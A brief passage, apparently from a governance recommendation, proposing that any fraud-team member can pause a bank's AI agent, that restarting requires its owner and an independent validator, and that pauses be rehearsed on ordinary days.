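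The bank should let anyone on the fraud team pause the agent, but require both its owner and an independent validator to agree before it restarts. It should also rehearse a pause on an ordinary working day to find out whether the script still runs and whether analysts remember how to search the call-centre notes.
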